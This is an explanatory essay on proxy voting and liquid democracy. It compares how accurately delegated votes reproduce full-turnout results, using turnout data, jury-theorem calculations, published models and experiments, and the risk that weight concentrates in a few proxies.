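# Proxy voting when turnout is low: how accurate it is compared with full participation, and the risk of over-powerful proxies

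## Low turnout, proxies and what counts as the right result

Proxy voting lets a member of a voting body hand their vote to another person, who casts it for them. In 1635–36 the colony of Massachusetts let its frontier towns keep some voters at home as guards and send in their votes by proxy. Shareholders use proxies at company meetings today, as do some clubs and legislatures. Voting theorists also took an interest because few people take part in most votes, and a proxy gives those who stay away some say in the outcome. We can judge how well this works by how close the result comes to the one all the members together would have produced or, where the question has a correct answer, by how often the result is correct. It also depends on how the votes are distributed among proxies, since a few proxies who hold most of them may decide worse than an ordinary crowd.

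The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for actuaries in the UK, elected its council in July 2026. According to IFoA's *Council Election 2026* (2026), 1,770 of the 19,384 eligible members voted, or 9.1%. Fifteen people stood for nine seats. The last winner got 453 votes and the first loser 442, a margin of eleven votes in an election where 17,614 members did not vote. Even the top candidate, with 846 votes, was chosen by only about 4% of eligible members.

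### How many people vote

Other membership bodies also have low turnout, as the actuaries do. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET, 2026) reported 7,195 voters out of 109,943 in its March trustee election, a turnout of 6.5%. When Andrea Egan won the leadership of UNISON, the British public-service union, in December 2025, PoliticsHome reported 98,251 ballots from 1,404,684 eligible voters. Egan took 60% of the ballots, so about one eligible voter in 24 voted for the winner. The IEEE Computer Society, an international body of computing professionals, had a turnout of 13.04% in 2025. One of the higher figures is 31.77%, from the *2026–27 Executive Council Election Results* (2026) of AAPOR, the American association of opinion pollsters.

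In *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, Meir (2025) collected typical turnout rates from several other settings but warned that the collection was not systematic. Much more data is available for company votes. *Freeriders and Underdogs* (Zachariadis, Cvijanovic and Groen-Xu, 2025) covers 65,022 proposals at US firms from 2003 to 2020 and 98,242 at firms elsewhere from 2013 to 2020.

| Setting | Turnout | Source |
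|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 52–62% | Meir |
| Swiss referendums | 30–80% | Meir |
| Members of the Israeli parliament | 53% | Meir |
| Participatory budgeting (residents vote on how to spend public money) | 1–14% | Meir |
| Company votes, all shares, US | 72% | Zachariadis and colleagues |
| Company votes, all shares, outside the US | 42% | Zachariadis and colleagues |
| Company votes without insiders and investment funds, US | 24% | Zachariadis and colleagues |
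| Company votes without insiders and investment funds, outside the US | 5% | Zachariadis and colleagues |

The company figures are based on shares, not people. Insiders and investment funds routinely vote, and US funds were legally required to do so throughout the period. The other holders, including hedge funds and small private investors, vote less than a quarter of their shares in the US and a twentieth elsewhere.

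Turnout in Switzerland, which holds national votes several times a year, varies considerably from vote to vote. It averaged 46.0% in 2011–2020, according to the federal statistics office's table *Stimmbeteiligung 1911–2020* (BFS, 2021). Le News' *Swiss voters deliver a double no on inheritance tax on super rich* (2025) put it at about 43% for the vote of 30 November 2025. Swissinfo gave 56% for March 2026, and turnout reached roughly 59% in June, when an initiative against a "10-million Switzerland" was on the ballot. People who were older, better educated, richer and attached to a party contributed most to the higher turnout in June, according to *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse Juni 2026* (2026), the polling institute gfs.bern's summary of its post-vote survey.

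Turnout differs most clearly by age. In *Das alte Stimmvolk*, an analysis for the think tank Avenir Suisse, Rühli (2026) averaged turnout records from three cantons and two cities. About 30% of people aged 25 to 29 voted, compared with more than 60% of those in their seventies. The median eligible Swiss voter is 53.5 years old, and Rühli estimates that the median age of those who vote is 59.6.

One vote among thousands almost never decides anything, so even a small effort, such as spending an evening reading the candidates' statements, outweighs what a voter can expect to gain by voting. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting, and Meir points out that, on this reasoning, it is surprising that turnout is so far above zero. A proxy reduces the effort, because the member has to judge only one person and can leave the reading to them.

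### Proxies, weight and chains of delegation

The word "proxy" covers two rather different arrangements. The National Trust's *How to vote in your AGM*, a guide for members of the British conservation charity, offers both. Members can tell the chair of the meeting which way to vote on each resolution, or they can tick a "discretionary" box and let the chair vote as the chair sees fit. An instruction of the first kind works much like a postal ballot. A discretionary vote hands over the decision itself, and that is the arrangement voting theorists study. For them a *proxy* is a voter who casts other people's votes as well as their own, and who decides how to cast them. (The Trust allows discretionary votes on resolutions but not in elections.)

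An *active voter* votes in person, whether in a hall or online. An *absent voter* does not vote in person but may appoint a proxy. *Direct voting* counts one vote for each active voter and none for absent voters. A proxy's *weight* is the number of votes they cast, including their own.

The modern proposal dates from the 1960s. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock suggested that citizens could watch legislative debates on television and either vote by wire or leave the vote to a representative of their choice. In 1969 James C. Miller III, later Ronald Reagan's budget director, proposed that everyone be free to vote on any question or name a proxy for it.

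Later writers added *transitive delegation*, in which a proxy may pass on all the votes they hold to another proxy. This is the core of what its supporters call liquid democracy. In *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, Li and Pournaras (2026) define a voter's weight using a diagram with an arrow from each person to the proxy they chose. The weight is the number of people whose path along the arrows ends at that voter.

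Suppose Anna, Ben, Carla, David and Eva must choose between two venues for a meeting. Anna and Eva vote for different venues. Ben delegates his vote to Anna, Carla delegates hers to Ben, and David delegates his to Eva. Carla's vote passes through Ben to Anna, so Anna's venue wins 3 to 2. If the rules forbid passing on delegated votes, Carla's vote is not counted and the result is a 2 to 2 tie. If Anna had delegated to Carla instead of voting, Anna, Ben and Carla would form a loop with no voter at the end, and Eva's venue would win 2 to 0.

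Votes are also lost when a popular proxy does not vote. Li and Pournaras illustrate this with ten voters, six of whom prefer the first of two options. One person collects the delegations but abstains, so five ballots go uncounted and the second option wins.

### Two standards for a right result

The right choice of venue depends only on what the members want, so the natural benchmark is the *full-turnout result*, meaning what the same voting rule would give if every member voted. Zachariadis and colleagues use this benchmark when they estimate that 14% of US company proposals and 11% of those elsewhere end against the majority's wishes. Rühli mentions an argument against the benchmark, that voluntary turnout is itself informative because people who bother to vote show that they care about the outcome. Someone who holds that view has little reason to want proxies voting on behalf of people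 who hardly care.

Other questions, such as whether a defendant committed the crime or which of two bridge designs will carry the load, have a *correct answer*, even if nobody can be sure of it when the vote is held. On these questions, a vote with full turnout is only an attempt to find that answer, and it can be wrong.

If the full-turnout result is the benchmark, proxies can at best reproduce it. But they can do better than full turnout at finding the correct answer, because a vote may move from someone who would have guessed to someone who knows. Meir expects such gains mostly when people don't vote because they are unsure which option is right, and less when they don't vote because it is a nuisance.

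### Loss, bias and variance

To compare voting methods, theorists need a measure of how far a result strays from its benchmark. *Loss* is the average squared distance between the two, where the average runs over all the different sets of people who might happen to vote. Write X for the result, b for the benchmark and E[X] for the average result. The gap X − b is then the sum of two parts, X − E[X] and E[X] − b. Square the sum and take the average, and the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average themselves average zero. What remains is:

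loss = (E[X] − b)² + variance of X

The *bias*, E[X] − b, is large when the active voters differ systematically from the membership. The *variance* is large when so few people vote that the result depends on who happened to show up.

An invented case gives a feel for the sizes. A large association sets its annual fee by averaging the ballots. Younger members, 40% of the total, want £100, and older members, the other 60%, want £200. At full turnout the fee is £160. Now let only some members vote, and treat each ballot as a random draw. If both groups are equally likely to vote, the average result is still £160. If older members are twice as likely to vote, roughly the Swiss pattern, they cast three quarters of the ballots. The average result is then £175, a bias of £15. The losses, as squared bias plus variance, are:

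| | 24 ballots | 240 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally likely to vote | 0 + 100 = 100 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Older members twice as likely to vote | 225 + 78 = 303 | 225 + 8 = 233 |

Collecting ten times as many ballots cuts the variance to a tenth but does not change the bias. The 98,251 ballots in the UNISON election were therefore more than enough to keep random error small, but they could not correct any skew in who voted.

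For a choice between two options, the benchmark option scores 0 and the other scores 1. The squared distance is then 1 when the wrong option wins and 0 when the right one does, so the loss is the probability of a wrong result. Meir uses an electorate in which 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. If three randomly chosen voters decide, B wins about 35% of the time. With 11 random voters, B wins about 25% of the time, and with 101, about 2%. But if 30% of A's supporters vote and 50% of B's do, A gets 18 votes per hundred members and B gets 20, and B's victory becomes more certain as the electorate grows. A is safe from this kind of upset only if fewer than 20% of members stay away, since A would then win even if every absentee were an A supporter. In an association with 9% turnout, 91% stay away, far above that limit.

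Proxies affect both parts of the loss. If absent younger members appoint younger proxies, the average fee moves back towards £160 and the bias shrinks. But the variance may grow, because a result decided by a few proxies with many votes each is as variable as one from a much smaller number of equal ballots. That smaller number is called the *effective number of votes*.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

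In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for having many voters decide a question that has a correct answer. Its assumptions are that every voter has the same *competence*, meaning the probability of picking the correct answer when voting alone, and that voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more or less likely. If competence is above one half, the majority in any odd-sized group of three or more voters is right more often than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

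If each voter has a competence of 2/3, one voter is right with probability 0.667. Three voters produce a correct majority if all three are right (probability 8/27) or exactly two are (12/27), for a total of 20/27, or 0.741. The same calculation gives 0.790 for five voters and 0.827 for seven. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when competence is below one half. At a competence of 1/3, a majority of seven voters is right with probability 0.173, about half as often as one voter.

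These results assume that voters make mistakes independently. A majority corrects individual mistakes because different people make them, so it can't help when everyone is wrong together. Suppose the seven voters judge for themselves on half of all questions, and on the other half they all follow the same newspaper, which is right two times in three. The majority is then right with probability 0.747, barely better than a majority of three independent voters. Adding voters can't raise the probability above 0.833, because on the newspaper's half of the questions a million readers are no more reliable than one.

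Delegation makes errors correlated in the same way, since every vote a proxy holds is wrong whenever the proxy is. If three of the seven voters appoint a fourth, that proxy has a weight of 4 and decides every question alone, so the group is only as accurate as the proxy. If each voter is right with probability 2/3, accuracy falls from 0.827 when all seven vote directly to 0.667 with the proxy. To match direct voting, the proxy would have to be right 82.7% of the time.

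## The case for proxies: recovering what everyone would have chosen

In the last example, a proxy with four of the seven votes decided everything alone, regardless of why the three voters who delegated to that person had done so. But if absent voters choose proxies who think as they do, the proxies' weights reflect the absent voters' views, and a few active voters can come much closer to the full-turnout result than their number suggests. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2017), by Cohensius, Mannor and colleagues, calculates how much closer.

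### Backing the nearest active voter

Suppose a union has to settle its pension policy on a scale from 0 to 10, and every member has a preferred point on it. The membership is large enough to describe by the share of people at each part of the scale. A random n members attend the meeting as active voters, and every absent member names the nearest active voter as proxy. The meeting then adopts either the median or the mean position. Cohensius and colleagues compare this result with the median or mean of the whole membership, first with one vote per active voter and then with each active voter weighted by the share of members nearest to them.

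In their illustration, opinions spread evenly over the scale, so the full-turnout result is 5 under either rule. Four members turn up, at positions 1, 3, 6 and 7. The boundaries between the members' groups of supporters lie halfway between neighbouring positions, at 2, 4.5 and 6.5.

| Active voter at | Backed by members from | Weight (tenths of the membership) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 to 4.5 | 2.5 |
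| 6 | 4.5 to 6.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 6.5 to 10 | 3.5 |

Without proxies, the mean is (1 + 3 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25. With proxies, it is (2 × 1 + 2.5 × 3 + 2 × 6 + 3.5 × 7)/10 = 4.6, so the error relative to 5 falls from 0.75 to 0.4. Under the median rule, with ties going to the lower position, direct voting gives 3 and the weighted vote gives 6, the closest of the four positions to 5.

The weights are slightly unequal, so the effective number of votes has dropped from 4 to about 3.8. The result is nevertheless more accurate, because the member at 7 has the largest weight, which comes from representing the three tenths of the membership who want more than 7, none of whom came.

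### The median rule

Under the median rule, proxies chosen in this way never make the result worse than direct voting. Let M be the median of the whole membership and J the active voter closest to M. At least half of all members stand at M or to its right. Each of them is nearer to J than to any active voter on J's left, so each backs J or somebody further right. By the same reasoning, at least half of all members back J or somebody further left, which makes J the weighted median. Direct voting also returns the position of some active voter, and none of them is closer to M than J is. The proof holds for any spread of opinions and any set of active voters.

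The size of the gain depends on how opinions spread. Take an even spread from −1 to 1, so that M is 0, and let z be the distance from M to J. Then z is also the share of members who stand closer to the middle than J does, and z² is the chance that two further members, picked at random, would both stand closer than all n active voters. Among n + 2 random members every pair is equally likely to be the closest two, and there are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 pairs. The average of z², which is the loss, is therefore

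loss with proxies = 2/((n + 1)(n + 2))

Without proxies, and with n odd, the result is the middle one of n random positions. The standard formula for its variance gives a loss of 1/(n + 2), so proxies divide the loss by (n + 1)/2. Nine active voters with proxies have a loss of 1/55, the same as 53 people voting directly, and 25 active voters with proxies have the same loss as 349 people voting directly.

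For other distributions, Cohensius and colleagues prove that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n without proxies, and to 1/n² with proxies if the distribution is symmetric. They conjecture that the 1/n² rate also holds for asymmetric distributions, and their simulations on skewed distributions support this. Symmetry isn't needed, because the chance that all n active voters stand further than z from M is the nth power of the chance that one of them does, whatever the shape of the distribution. The 1/n² rate follows whenever opinions lie within a bounded range and the median does not fall in an empty stretch of it. If the distribution is also smooth around the median, proxies cut the loss by a factor of about n/2 when n is large.

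In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) use this accuracy to counter fake accounts that vote alongside genuine members. Their method adds invented votes for the status quo, which makes it harder for the fake accounts to force a change, but also harder for genuine members to change anything when many of them are absent. If a few random members vote and the rest delegate to the nearest of them, the method works well even at low turnout.

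### The mean rule

When the result is an average, as with the association's fee, weighting can occasionally hurt. Delegation in effect moves each absent member from their own position to their proxy's. If opinions again spread evenly from −1 to 1, the moves between two neighbouring active voters don't change the mean, because members in the left half of the gap move left and those in the right half move right by the same distances. Only the members beyond the outermost active voters shift it.

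Let u be the share of members to the left of the leftmost active voter. They occupy a stretch 2u wide and all move right, by u on average, which raises the mean by u × u. The share v beyond the rightmost active voter lowers it by v². So

result − true mean = u² − v²

On a scale of width W, the error is W/2 times as large. In the union example, u is 0.1 and v is 0.3, so the error is 5 × (0.01 − 0.09) = −0.4, which matches the gap between 4.6 and 5. If the member at 3 went home, the result would still be 4.6, as Cohensius and colleagues also show.

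To get the loss we need the average of (u² − v²)², which is u⁴ − 2u²v² + v⁴. The counting trick from the median rule works here too. The quantity u⁴ is the chance that four further random members would all stand to the left of every active voter. All orderings of n + 4 random members are equally likely, so this averages 24/D, where D = (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4). By symmetry v⁴ has the same average. And u²v² is the chance that two particular newcomers would take the two leftmost places and the other two the two rightmost, which averages 4/D. The total is 24 − 8 + 24 = 40, so

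loss with proxies = 40/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4))

Without proxies the loss is 1/(3n). Nine active voters with proxies now match 143 direct voters, and 25 match about 4,750.

The published rates are different, and they are wrong. The conference paper gives a loss of 8/n², but its weights add up to 2 instead of 1, which doubles every error and quadruples the loss. If 8/n² were right, proxies would do worse than direct voting whenever fewer than 24 people voted. In the fuller version that Cohensius and colleagues posted in 2016, the weights are correct and the proof ends at 2/n², although the proposition states 8/n². That proof contains a correct formula for the error, (s₁ + sₙ)/2 + (s₁² − sₙ²)/4, where s₁ and sₙ are the outermost active voters, and this equals u² − v². The first term alone would give a loss of 2/n², but the second term cancels most of the first, so the true loss falls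 roughly as 40/n⁴. The case for proxies under the mean rule is therefore stronger than either version claims.

The corrected formula holds for one and two active voters. With one, who then holds every vote, it gives a loss of 1/3, the same as direct voting, as it must. With two active voters whose positions have a simple mean of m and are 2d apart, the weighted mean is m(1 − d). The average of its square over all possible pairs is 1/9, which matches the formula's 40/(3 × 4 × 5 × 6). Direct voting by two people has a higher loss of 1/6.

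When only two members vote, letting the others delegate to the nearer voter never makes the result less accurate than the simple mean of the two votes, provided the distribution of members' positions is symmetric and does not dip in the middle. If the simple mean lies to the right of the centre, more than half of the members are to the left of that mean and so closer to the left-hand voter. Their delegated votes give that voter more weight, which moves the result back to the left.

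Proxies can make the result less accurate when there are only three active voters. In an example from Cohensius and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1, two active voters stand at 1/4 and one at 1. Their simple mean is 1/2, exactly right. With proxies, everyone below 5/8 backs the pair at 1/4 and everyone above backs the voter at 1, so the result is 5/8 × 1/4 + 3/8 × 1 = 17/32, which is 1/32 too high. The corrected formula gives the same error, since u = 1/4, v = 0 and half of 1/16 is 1/32. With the conference paper's weights the error would be 1/16. Direct voting is right here by luck, because the two moderately low positions happen to balance the extreme one. The proxy result is too high because the quarter of the membership below 1/4 is counted at 1/4, and nobody stands above 1 to offset that.

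*Liquid Democracy*, a Harvard lecture (Procaccia, 2021), gives a more extreme example. A thousand active voters are at 1/2 and one is at 1. Direct voting gives almost exactly 1/2. With proxies, the voter at 1 also votes on behalf of everyone above 3/4, a quarter of the membership, and the result rises to 0.625. If opinions really were spread evenly, a random draw would practically never produce such a group of active voters, so the average loss can be very low even though individual cases go wrong.

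The gaps between active voters cancel exactly because members are evenly spread. Cohensius and colleagues therefore also simulated five other distributions, some skewed and one with most members near the two ends. Proxies substantially lowered the average loss of the mean in all five.

### Many yes-or-no questions

When opinions lie on a single line, similar people get similar proxies and voting weight stays fairly well spread. Weight concentrates when members have to answer many yes-or-no questions at once and each absent voter picks one proxy for all of them. In the model for this case, each member has a personal error rate, the probability of disagreeing with the majority of the whole membership on any one question, and errors are independent. If the questions have correct answers, we can also read the error rate as one minus the voter's competence, because a very large membership that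 is right more often than not gets every question right by majority vote.

An absent voter backs the active voter whose answers most often match their own. If the absent voter's error rate is p and the active voter's is q, they disagree on a question with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals p + q(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, this probability grows with q, so the active voter with the lowest error rate looks closest. For example, an absent voter with p = 0.3 disagrees with an active voter who has q = 0.1 on 34% of questions, and with one who has q = 0.5 on half of them. Absent voters with p above one half back the worst active voter instead. With enough questions, chance has little effect on these choices, and nearly all the weight goes to the best and worst active voters.

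Take error rates spread evenly from 0 to 2/3, an average of 1/3. Three quarters of members have rates below one half, so the best active voter holds about 75% of the votes and decides every question. The effective number of votes is 1.6, however many people turn up. Cohensius and colleagues call this a "dictatorship of the best expert", although where no answer is correct the expert is simply the person who agrees most with the majority. (If most members had error rates above one half, and a minority were accurate enough to keep the average below it, the same logic would hand the vote to the worst active voter.)

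The lowest of n error rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 2/3 averages 2/(3(n + 1)). Without proxies, each active voter is wrong on a given question with probability 1/3, and the result is wrong when more than half of them are wrong.

| Active voters | Wrong answers without proxies | Wrong answers with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| 21 | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| 37 | 1.78% | 1.75% |
| 39 | 1.55% | 1.67% |
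| 101 | 0.03% | 0.65% |

A majority vote becomes more accurate than the best single voter at between 37 and 39 voters. Beyond that the gap widens fast, because the majority's error falls exponentially with the number of voters, while the best voter's error falls only as 1/n. The crossing point is much higher when voters are less accurate. If error rates spread from 0 to 0.9, with an average of 0.45, it comes at roughly 950 voters. In every row of the table, full participation would have answered every question correctly, so the proxies recover part of the accuracy lost to low turnout.

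### Tests on real preferences

The theory assumes very many questions and voters who err independently. Cohensius and colleagues dropped both assumptions and used real data from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. One source was approval ballots from the French presidential election of 2002, on which voters in several regions marked which of the 16 candidates they approved of. Each candidate counted as one yes-or-no question. The others were people's rankings of sushi and students' rankings of courses at AGH, a university in Kraków. They turned each ranking into yes-or-no questions by asking, for each pair of items, whether the first ranked above the second. This gave 45 questions for sushi and 36 for courses, and each run used 15 of them, chosen at random. They then drew active voters at random, matched everyone else to the nearest active voter, and compared the result with the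 majority of the whole data set, averaging over 1,000 draws for each number of active voters.

Voters who agreed more with the overall majority got more weight, and the best ones got clearly more than an equal share. But nobody came near half of the votes, and the worst voters attracted no special following. Proxies lowered the loss in every data set, except that direct voting did better on the French ballots when very few people voted. The advantage of proxies grew with the number of active voters, whereas it shrinks in the table above.

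One reason is that fifteen questions are too few to identify the best voter reliably. Suppose an absent voter who is right 70% of the time chooses between two proxies, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. After 15 questions the absent voter ends up with the worse proxy roughly one time in three, and after 100 questions about one time in nine. These errors spread the votes over a group of good proxies, whose mistakes then partly cancel. Weak voters also make different mistakes from one another, so their answers are not alike and they do not collect each other's votes.

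A weakness of the experiment, though, is that it matched absent voters to proxies by their answers to the same fifteen questions the group was deciding, and someone who already has answers to all of them could simply vote.

Cohensius, Ben Porat and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Crowdsourcing via Proxy Voting*, removed most of this advantage on tasks that have correct answers. Online workers identified flags, dog breeds and heads of state, estimated building heights, or judged numbers of dots. Without proxies, twelve workers answered every question. With proxies, eight did so, and the money saved paid for followers who each answered a random fifth of the questions, which kept the total number of paid answers the same. Each follower's vote went to whichever of the eight agreed with them most on that fifth.

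Proxy voting reduced the average error on six of the seven tasks, by 31% for flags, 7 to 13% on four others and 1.5% for counting dots. The error rose by 2% on the seventh, judging which of two pictures had more dots. Proxies worked best when workers differed widely in ability and when there were many possible wrong answers. Having many wrong answers helps because people who misidentify a flag often name different countries, whereas people who get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer. In the flag task, the best of ten leaders received about twice the weight of the worst. The worst leader still received more weight than some better ones because a group of workers who did worse than random guessing gave similar answers to that leader's.

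### Voters who do not know which option serves them

So far, at least on matters of preference, everyone who votes has cast the ballot they would wish to cast, and the problem has been that too few people vote. Green-Armytage (2015), in *Direct voting and proxy voting*, starts from a different problem, which is that people may know what they value but not which option on the ballot serves it. In his example of tax reform, a voter may have a settled view on how to balance equality against total output, but know too little about the tax code, or about how people respond to taxes, to say which policy strikes that balance.

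In his model, a voter has a true position on each issue and votes at that position plus an error, which is larger for people who know less about the issue. He calls the squared distance between a voter's true position and the vote cast in their name the *expressive loss*. If the voter votes directly, the average loss is the average of their own squared error. If they delegate, it is the average of (Δ − e)², where Δ is the gap between the voter's true position and the proxy's, and e is the proxy's own error. When Δ and e are unrelated and errors average zero, this equals the average of Δ² plus the average of e². A voter whose own squared error averages 4 would then reduce their average loss to 2 by choosing a proxy who stands 1 away and whose squared error averages 1.

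Green-Armytage concludes that adding the option of a proxy can only lower a voter's expected expressive loss. This follows almost directly from his assumptions that voters know how well informed they and each possible proxy are, know how far they may be misjudging a proxy's values, and delegate only when doing so lowers their expected loss.

His argument for letting proxies pass votes on is weaker. He reasons that if a proxy finds someone who serves them better, the people who backed that proxy will also gain on average. This depends on the delegations not all moving in the same direction. Suppose Ben's position is 0 and his own squared error averages 3. He delegates to Anna, whose position is −1 and whose squared error averages 1.44, so his expected loss is 1 + 1.44 = 2.44. Anna then finds a perfectly informed proxy at −2 and passes the votes on, because her loss falls from 1.44 to 1. Ben's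 loss rises to 4, which is more than the 3 he would expect if he voted himself.

Green-Armytage defines *systematic loss* as the squared distance between the median of the votes cast and the median of everyone's true positions. His benchmark is what a fully informed electorate would choose, which a full turnout of poorly informed people can miss. Expressive loss does not always cause systematic loss, he argues, because unrelated errors that average zero roughly cancel in a large electorate. Direct voting then already comes close to the benchmark, and proxies improve individual ballots without changing the outcome much. Proxies matter more when many voters make the same mistake, for instance because one side spent far more on its campaign. They can also introduce shared mistakes. If voters generally think the available proxies are further left than they are, they will choose proxies who are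 too far right, and the result will be too far right as well.

Unrelated errors do not always cancel under the median rule, however, so proxies can help more than Green-Armytage claims. Suppose 60% of an electorate truly want 0 and 40% want 10, so the informed median is 0. If everyone votes directly, with unrelated, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 5, the median vote is about 3.6, because the errors push about half of the 60% above 0 but few of the 40% below it. If each voter instead delegated to a well-informed person who shared their view, the result would be 0 again, which is more accurate than the direct vote even though everyone took part in it.

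Green-Armytage credits the economist Dan Alger with showing in 2006 that, when representatives' positions are fixed, giving each representative the votes of the people who choose them brings the legislature as close as it can get to the median voter. This is the median result of Cohensius and colleagues in a political setting.

### What the results depend on

The losses calculated above assume that active voters are a random sample of the membership. For the median, this assumption affects only the size of the gain from proxies, because the proof that proxies never hurt holds for any group of active voters, however skewed. Cohensius and colleagues also show that the median result still applies when people abstain because their vote would change nothing.

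A body that uses proxies can choose them deliberately. In *Representative Proxy Voting*, Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2020) place candidates, voters and proxies on a line and look for a set of proxies that works for any electorate, meaning that every possible voter's favourite candidate is within a set distance of the favourite of that voter's nearest proxy. A relatively small number of well-placed proxies is enough, and the paper gives an efficient method for finding the best arrangement. Under voting rules that always elect a candidate who would beat each rival head to head, the winner is then similarly close to the winner under direct voting.

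Absent voters must also know where they stand. *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023) objects that people delegate partly to avoid working out and communicating their position, and therefore gives active voters only partial information about where their potential followers stand. The objection is strongest on a single scale, where voters who know their position can quickly give it as a number. It is weaker when there are dozens of questions, since a member may be able to say that a particular colleague usually agrees with them without having looked at any of the questions.

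The case for proxies depends most on the assumption that everyone delegates, and to the nearest active voter. Cohensius, Ben Porat and colleagues let some of their online workers choose a leader and found that they tended to pick the closest. They also cite participants' comments, including one explaining that choosing someone with similar guesses would save time. These workers earned money for correct answers and could directly compare the leaders' guesses with their own.

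If some absent voters pick an active voter at random instead of the nearest one, their votes spread evenly over the active voters and pull the weighted median towards the simple median. The result ends up somewhere between the two. Any position in that range is at least as accurate as the simple median, because no active voter is closer to the true median than the one nearest choice would select. Under the median rule, random carelessness can therefore erase the gain from proxies but can't make the result worse than direct voting, whereas mistakes that favour one side can.

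Li and Pournaras tested proxies in a way that comes closer to how people would choose in practice. In the Swiss town of Aarau, residents distributed points among local projects competing for 50,000 francs. Li and Pournaras used survey data on 222 of these voters to score their expertise. They then removed the ballots of the less expert half and calculated the share of project pairs that stayed in the same order as in the outcome with all 222. Without proxies, the share was 0.847. It fell to 0.831 when they gave each missing voter a proxy from the most expert tenth or so, with a better chance of getting one who resembled the voter in age, district and political leaning.

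The town used a proportional rule for choosing projects. Under the simpler rule of funding projects in order of their points until the money runs out, the match fell further, from 0.811 to 0.710. The missing half of voters had a mean age of 43, compared with 52 to 54 for the others. They had given 64% of the points for a free clothes exchange, which lost its funding when they dropped out. A proxy of similar age from the same district might not care about a clothes exchange. Li and Pournaras recovered the most accuracy when each proxy cast the average ballot of the people they represented instead of the proxy's own ballot. A real proxy could do this only if those people had said what they wanted.

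## The case against: a few powerful proxies can do worse than everyone voting

When one person ended up with three quarters of the votes in the yes-or-no model, proxies made the result less accurate once 39 people turned up. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2021) proved in *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* that having members delegate only to people who clearly know more than they do isn't enough to prevent this problem. Their theorem, first published in 2018, compares delegation with a vote in which every member takes part, and it is the main theoretical argument against proxies.

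### Neighbours and local rules

The members vote on a question with two options, one of them correct. Each member's competence is their probability of voting correctly, and errors are independent. A network links each member to the people they know, called their neighbours. A member *approves* a neighbour whose competence is higher than their own by at least a fixed margin α, and may delegate only to neighbours they approve. A delegate can pass votes on to someone else, but loops can't form, because every step leads to somebody more competent. Those who don't delegate cast all the votes they hold, and the weighted majority decides.

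Suppose α is 0.15, and a member with competence 0.6 knows four people whose competences are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The member approves the last two but can't tell which is better, because they don't know anyone's competence as a number. A *local delegation rule* sets the probability of delegating to each approved neighbour using only who the member's neighbours are and which of them the member approves. Picking an approved neighbour at random is a local rule, but picking one who won't pass the vote on isn't, because the member would need to know what the neighbour is about to do.

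These assumptions favour proxy voting. Nobody delegates to a less competent person, and everybody recognises who is clearly better. Kahng and colleagues chose them deliberately, because a negative result is stronger if it holds even under favourable conditions.

The *gain* of a rule in a given network is the probability of a correct result under the rule minus the probability when everyone votes directly. A rule has *positive gain* if there is some γ > 0 such that, for every sufficiently large number of members, at least one network has a gain of at least γ. A rule *does no harm* if, for every ε > 0, all networks with sufficiently many members have a gain of at least −ε.

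Both conditions are weak. Positive gain requires only one favourable network of each size, and doing no harm allows losses in small groups as long as they shrink towards zero as groups grow. A rule under which nobody delegates does no harm but has no gain.

### One good proxy in the middle

In the simplest example from Kahng and colleagues, the network is a star. The member at the centre has a competence of 4/5, and the others, who know only the centre, each have a competence of 2/3. With α at 0.1, they all approve the centre, and under the rule "delegate if you can" they all hand over their votes.

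| Members | Correct when everyone votes directly | Correct when all delegate to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 80% |
| 7 | 85.6% | 80% |
| 101 | 99.98% | 80% |

By the jury theorem, direct voting becomes almost certain to give the correct answer as the membership grows. With delegation, accuracy stays at 80% in a body of any size, because only one person's judgement counts. (If only a handful of the outer members would otherwise vote, the centre is the better bet.)

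Every delegated vote moved to a more competent person, so the average competence behind the votes rose from about 67% to 80%. But the result also depends on how far the share of correct votes strays from its average. If voter i has weight w and competence p, the variance of that share is

variance = sum of w²p(1 − p) / (sum of w)²

With 101 direct votes, the correct share averages 66.8% with a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, so a wrong majority requires a result about 3.6 standard deviations below the average. When the centre holds every vote, the average is 80% but the standard deviation is 40 points, so a wrong majority requires a result only 0.75 standard deviations below the average.

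### The effective number of votes

If all voters have the same competence p, the variance simplifies to p(1 − p)/N, where

N = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

N is the effective number of votes. It equals the number of people voting if everyone has the same weight, and 1 if one person holds all the weight.

Take eleven members, of whom five vote, with weights 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares of the weights add up to 37, so N is 121/37, or about 3.3. Suppose each member is right with probability 2/3. The group decides correctly if the voter with weight 5 and at least one other are right, or if that voter is wrong and all four others are right. The probability of this is 0.724, slightly below the 0.741 for three equal voters and below the 0.878 for all eleven voting directly.

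Better proxies can make up for the lost votes. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, stress that a higher average competence doesn't settle the matter, because the sum of squared weights counts too. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its average, shows how the two trade off. Let m be the amount by which the average competence behind the votes exceeds one half. Then

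probability of a wrong result ≤ exp(−2m²N)

so the bound stays the same if m doubles while N falls to a quarter. In the example with eleven members, N falls by a factor of 3.4, so m has to grow by the square root of that, from 0.167 to about 0.31. The five voters would therefore need a competence of roughly 0.8 instead of 0.67, and an exact calculation with 0.8 gives 0.881, almost the same as eleven direct votes.

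The effective number, N, also gives a rough warning about outright control. If N is below 2, somebody must hold more than half the votes. If N is 4 or more, nobody does. Between 2 and 4, either is possible. In the example, N is 3.3 and nobody has a majority.

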